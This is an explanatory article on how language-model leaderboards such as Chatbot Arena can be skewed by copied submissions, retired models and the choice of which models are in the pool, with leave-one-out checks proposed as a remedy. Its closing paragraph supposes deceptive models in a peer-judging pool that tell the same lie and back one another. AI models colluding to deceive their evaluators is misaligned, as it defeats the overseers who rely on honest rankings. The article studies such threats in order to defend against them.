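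The copies repeated the original's results exactly, including its luck, instead of playing new matches. If A had won six more matches against C than its ability would predict, ten copies of C would give A sixty more lucky wins. A real copy would collect new votes, and much of this luck would even out. Picking whichever of the 54 models helps most when copied, using the same record, makes the problem worse, because a model with lucky results is more likely to be chosen. The gain of 15 places was possible with that record, but it would probably be smaller on a live leaderboard. A fairer test would choose the model using half of the votes and add the copies to the other half.

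Manipulating a larger leaderboard takes more copies, or copies with more votes. Arena's main text leaderboard has over five million votes, and Fleisig and colleagues expect that manipulating it would take more added models than in their dataset. When they varied the dataset from a quarter to twice its original size, adding up to ten copies remained about as effective, but each copy's number of matches grew with the dataset. The effect therefore depends on the copies' share of the votes, which a developer can't secure just by submitting copies, because Arena's operators control how often each model plays.

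The self-ranking remedy described earlier wouldn't prevent this. A simple defence is to avoid accepting many similar models at the same time. Fleisig and colleagues also propose changing how the scores are fitted.

### Harmonic weighting

Fleisig and colleagues base their proposal on a variant of the Borda count used in elections in Nauru, a Pacific island state. A voter's first choice gets 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. Unlike in the ordinary count, adjacent ranks near the bottom of a ballot differ by only a small fraction of a point, so adding candidates there has less effect. They cite research that found strategic nomination far less effective in Nauru than in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary count in some elections.

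To apply this to a leaderboard, they first rank the models by their head-to-head results. A win by the model at rank *r* then counts as

$$w=(1-\beta)+\frac{\beta}{r}$$

before the usual Bradley–Terry fit. At β = 0 every win counts fully, as on an ordinary leaderboard. At β = 0.75 a win by the top model still counts as 1, but a win by the tenth counts as only 0.325. The table shows how far up to ten copies could raise a model at different settings, and how closely each ranking agrees with the ordinary one, where a value of 1 means the same order.

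| β | Average best gain | Largest gain | Agreement with ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 places | 15 places | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.74 places | 14 places | 0.993 |
| 0.50 | 2.63 places | 10 places | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 2.81 places | 8 places | 0.946 |
| 1 | 4.39 places | 12 places | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer β = 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly increases the average gain. Even with no copies added, it also reverses the order of about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models in the original ranking. An operator who mainly wants to prevent small manipulations might prefer β = 0.5, which reduces the largest gain and very slightly reduces the average.

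In the three-model example, the weighting preserves the order by exaggerating the lead of the model that was ahead. With only A and B in the pool, A's 52 wins count fully and B's 48 wins count as 30, so A leads by 96 points instead of 14. When C joins, A's lead shrinks to about 64 points, but A stays first.

The result also depends on how the first ranking is made, which the paper describes in two ways. The appendix ranks models by how many others each one beats, which puts A first in the example. The main text uses head-to-head win rates. If this means the average win rate, B is first, and the weighted fit then puts B ahead of A by about 100 points. Under either rule, the weights depend on which models are in the pool, so adding a model can still change how much the other models' wins count.

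### Identical copies and retired models

Two identical models can also receive different ranks. In March 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B on Chatbot Arena without telling the operators (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the intervals overlapped.

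If these were the usual 95% margins, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about one time in four. The result is therefore what we should expect from chance in the votes, which also causes the "lottery ticket" effect described earlier. The result doesn't show whether the copies changed the order of other models.

The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which makes Aya and competes on the leaderboard. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena thanked them for the feedback and said it planned improvements, but it also disputed several facts. For instance, it objected to the claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard and gave a figure of 40.9%. Much of this disagreement seems to be about definitions. Singh and colleagues estimate that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and that models with only their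 weights open received another 29.7%, for a total close to LMArena's figure.

According to The Decoder, the operators denied that submitting several variants of a model automatically gives an advantage. In a first reply, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, they said that they published only the score of the model that the developer released. Willison objected that a developer can still test dozens of models and release the one with the highest score. The operators' policy does help if the released model keeps collecting votes, because its early luck then counts for less and less, but it helps much less if the model soon stops collecting them.

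Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in matches, though the operators officially listed only 47 as retired. When a model is retired rather than deleted, its old votes stay in the record and continue to affect the scores of its former opponents.

A retired model's results can become outdated if users' prompts change. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. If a model that was good in other languages were retired early, its old results would understate how well it would do on the newer mix of prompts, and its former opponents would keep wins they might not repeat.

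Singh and colleagues simulated a model's retirement using four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. Early matches were mainly on the first task and later ones mainly on the second. When D retired halfway through, B kept its good early record against D and avoided the later matches, which would mostly have been on the second task. B and C finished higher than they did when D continued to play, and A and D finished lower.

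A second simulation restricted which pairs of seven models could meet. The fit recovered the correct order when 2,000 matches were spread over all pairs, but it put models D, E, F and G in the wrong order when the same number of matches covered only a few pairs. If retirements split a leaderboard into two groups with no matches between them, nobody could tell from the votes how the groups compare.

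Both simulations show that retiring models can distort a ranking, but not how much it has distorted Arena's. The researchers chose win rates that differed sharply between tasks, and they didn't refit the real votes to measure the effect. The deletion tests don't measure it either, because they also remove a model's old matches. A direct test would compare the published ranking with one based only on recent votes between models that are still active.

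### Why the confidence interval leaves this out

Leaderboards usually show a confidence interval beside each score. Analysts calculate it either from a formula, as Oyarhoseini and colleagues do, or by resampling the recorded votes and refitting the scores many times. Both methods keep the list of models fixed, so the interval doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of models.

Suppose the three models in the example had played 10,000 matches per pair at the same win rates. With C in the pool, B would lead A by 27 points, with a margin of error of about 6. Without C, A would lead B by 14 points, with a margin of error of about 7. Both leads would look statistically secure, even though they rank A and B in opposite orders.

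### Leaving out each model in turn

An evaluator can measure this uncertainty with the same deletions researchers used on Arena. This works for any peer evaluation whose operator keeps the individual results.

1. Delete one model, recompute the scores and record the order of the others. Put the model back and repeat this for every model in the pool.
2. Do the same for each family. This step can reveal effects that the first one misses, because related models may have similar records. In the three-model example with a second copy of C, deleting either copy leaves B ahead of A, and only deleting both puts A first.
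3. For each deletion, delete the same number of matches at random at least 100 times. Note how far the ranks move in 95 of every 100 trials, and mark the deletions that move them further.
4. Publish each model's highest and lowest rank across the deletions beside its confidence interval, and name the model or family responsible for each extreme.

An entry might then read "rank 12; score 1289 ± 8; rank 10 to 13 with any one model left out; rank 9 to 13 with any one family left out." A buyer would see that this model's lead over the one in 13th place depends on which other models are listed.

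The range gives the most extreme results from a set of deletions. It has no probability attached, so it is not a confidence interval and should be kept separate from one. It tends to widen as the pool grows because there are more deletions to try. If a deletion leaves two groups of models with no matches between them, the evaluator should report that their relative order is unknown instead of printing a rank.

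The range also covers only the removal of models from the current pool. To estimate the effect of adding models, an evaluator can rank the models that were present at an earlier date, using only the votes between them, and then check how their order changes as later models are added.

These recalculations need little computing. Fleisig and colleagues found the best model to copy for each of the 55 models in under five minutes on one processor. On a leaderboard with hundreds of models, an evaluator could use the influence approximation to find the deletions most likely to matter, then refit the scores exactly for only those deletions.

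### When the deleted model is also a judge

In nearly all of these studies of language models, people cast the votes, so deleting a model removes only an opponent. One of the datasets used by Oyarhoseini and colleagues has verdicts from an AI judge, but they deleted a participant and kept the judge's remaining verdicts. No study deleted a model that was judging the others or serving as a reference for their scores, so we can't use the shifts of a few places on Arena to predict what would happen in those cases.

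To apply the leave-one-out procedure to peer judging, the evaluator should recalculate the ranking three times for each model: without its answers, without its votes, and without either. If the order changes only when the votes are removed, the model affects the ranking as a judge. When the judges' weights depend on their own scores, the evaluator must also recompute the weights after every deletion, or part of the model's influence will remain.

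To remove a model from peer prediction scores, the evaluator drops every pairing in which it was the source or the target and adds up the rest, without running the expert again. If the pool may contain deceptive models, the evaluator should also delete groups of models whose answers are unusually similar, even if they come from different developers. If the evaluator only deleted one model at a time, several that tell the same lie would go on supporting one another.
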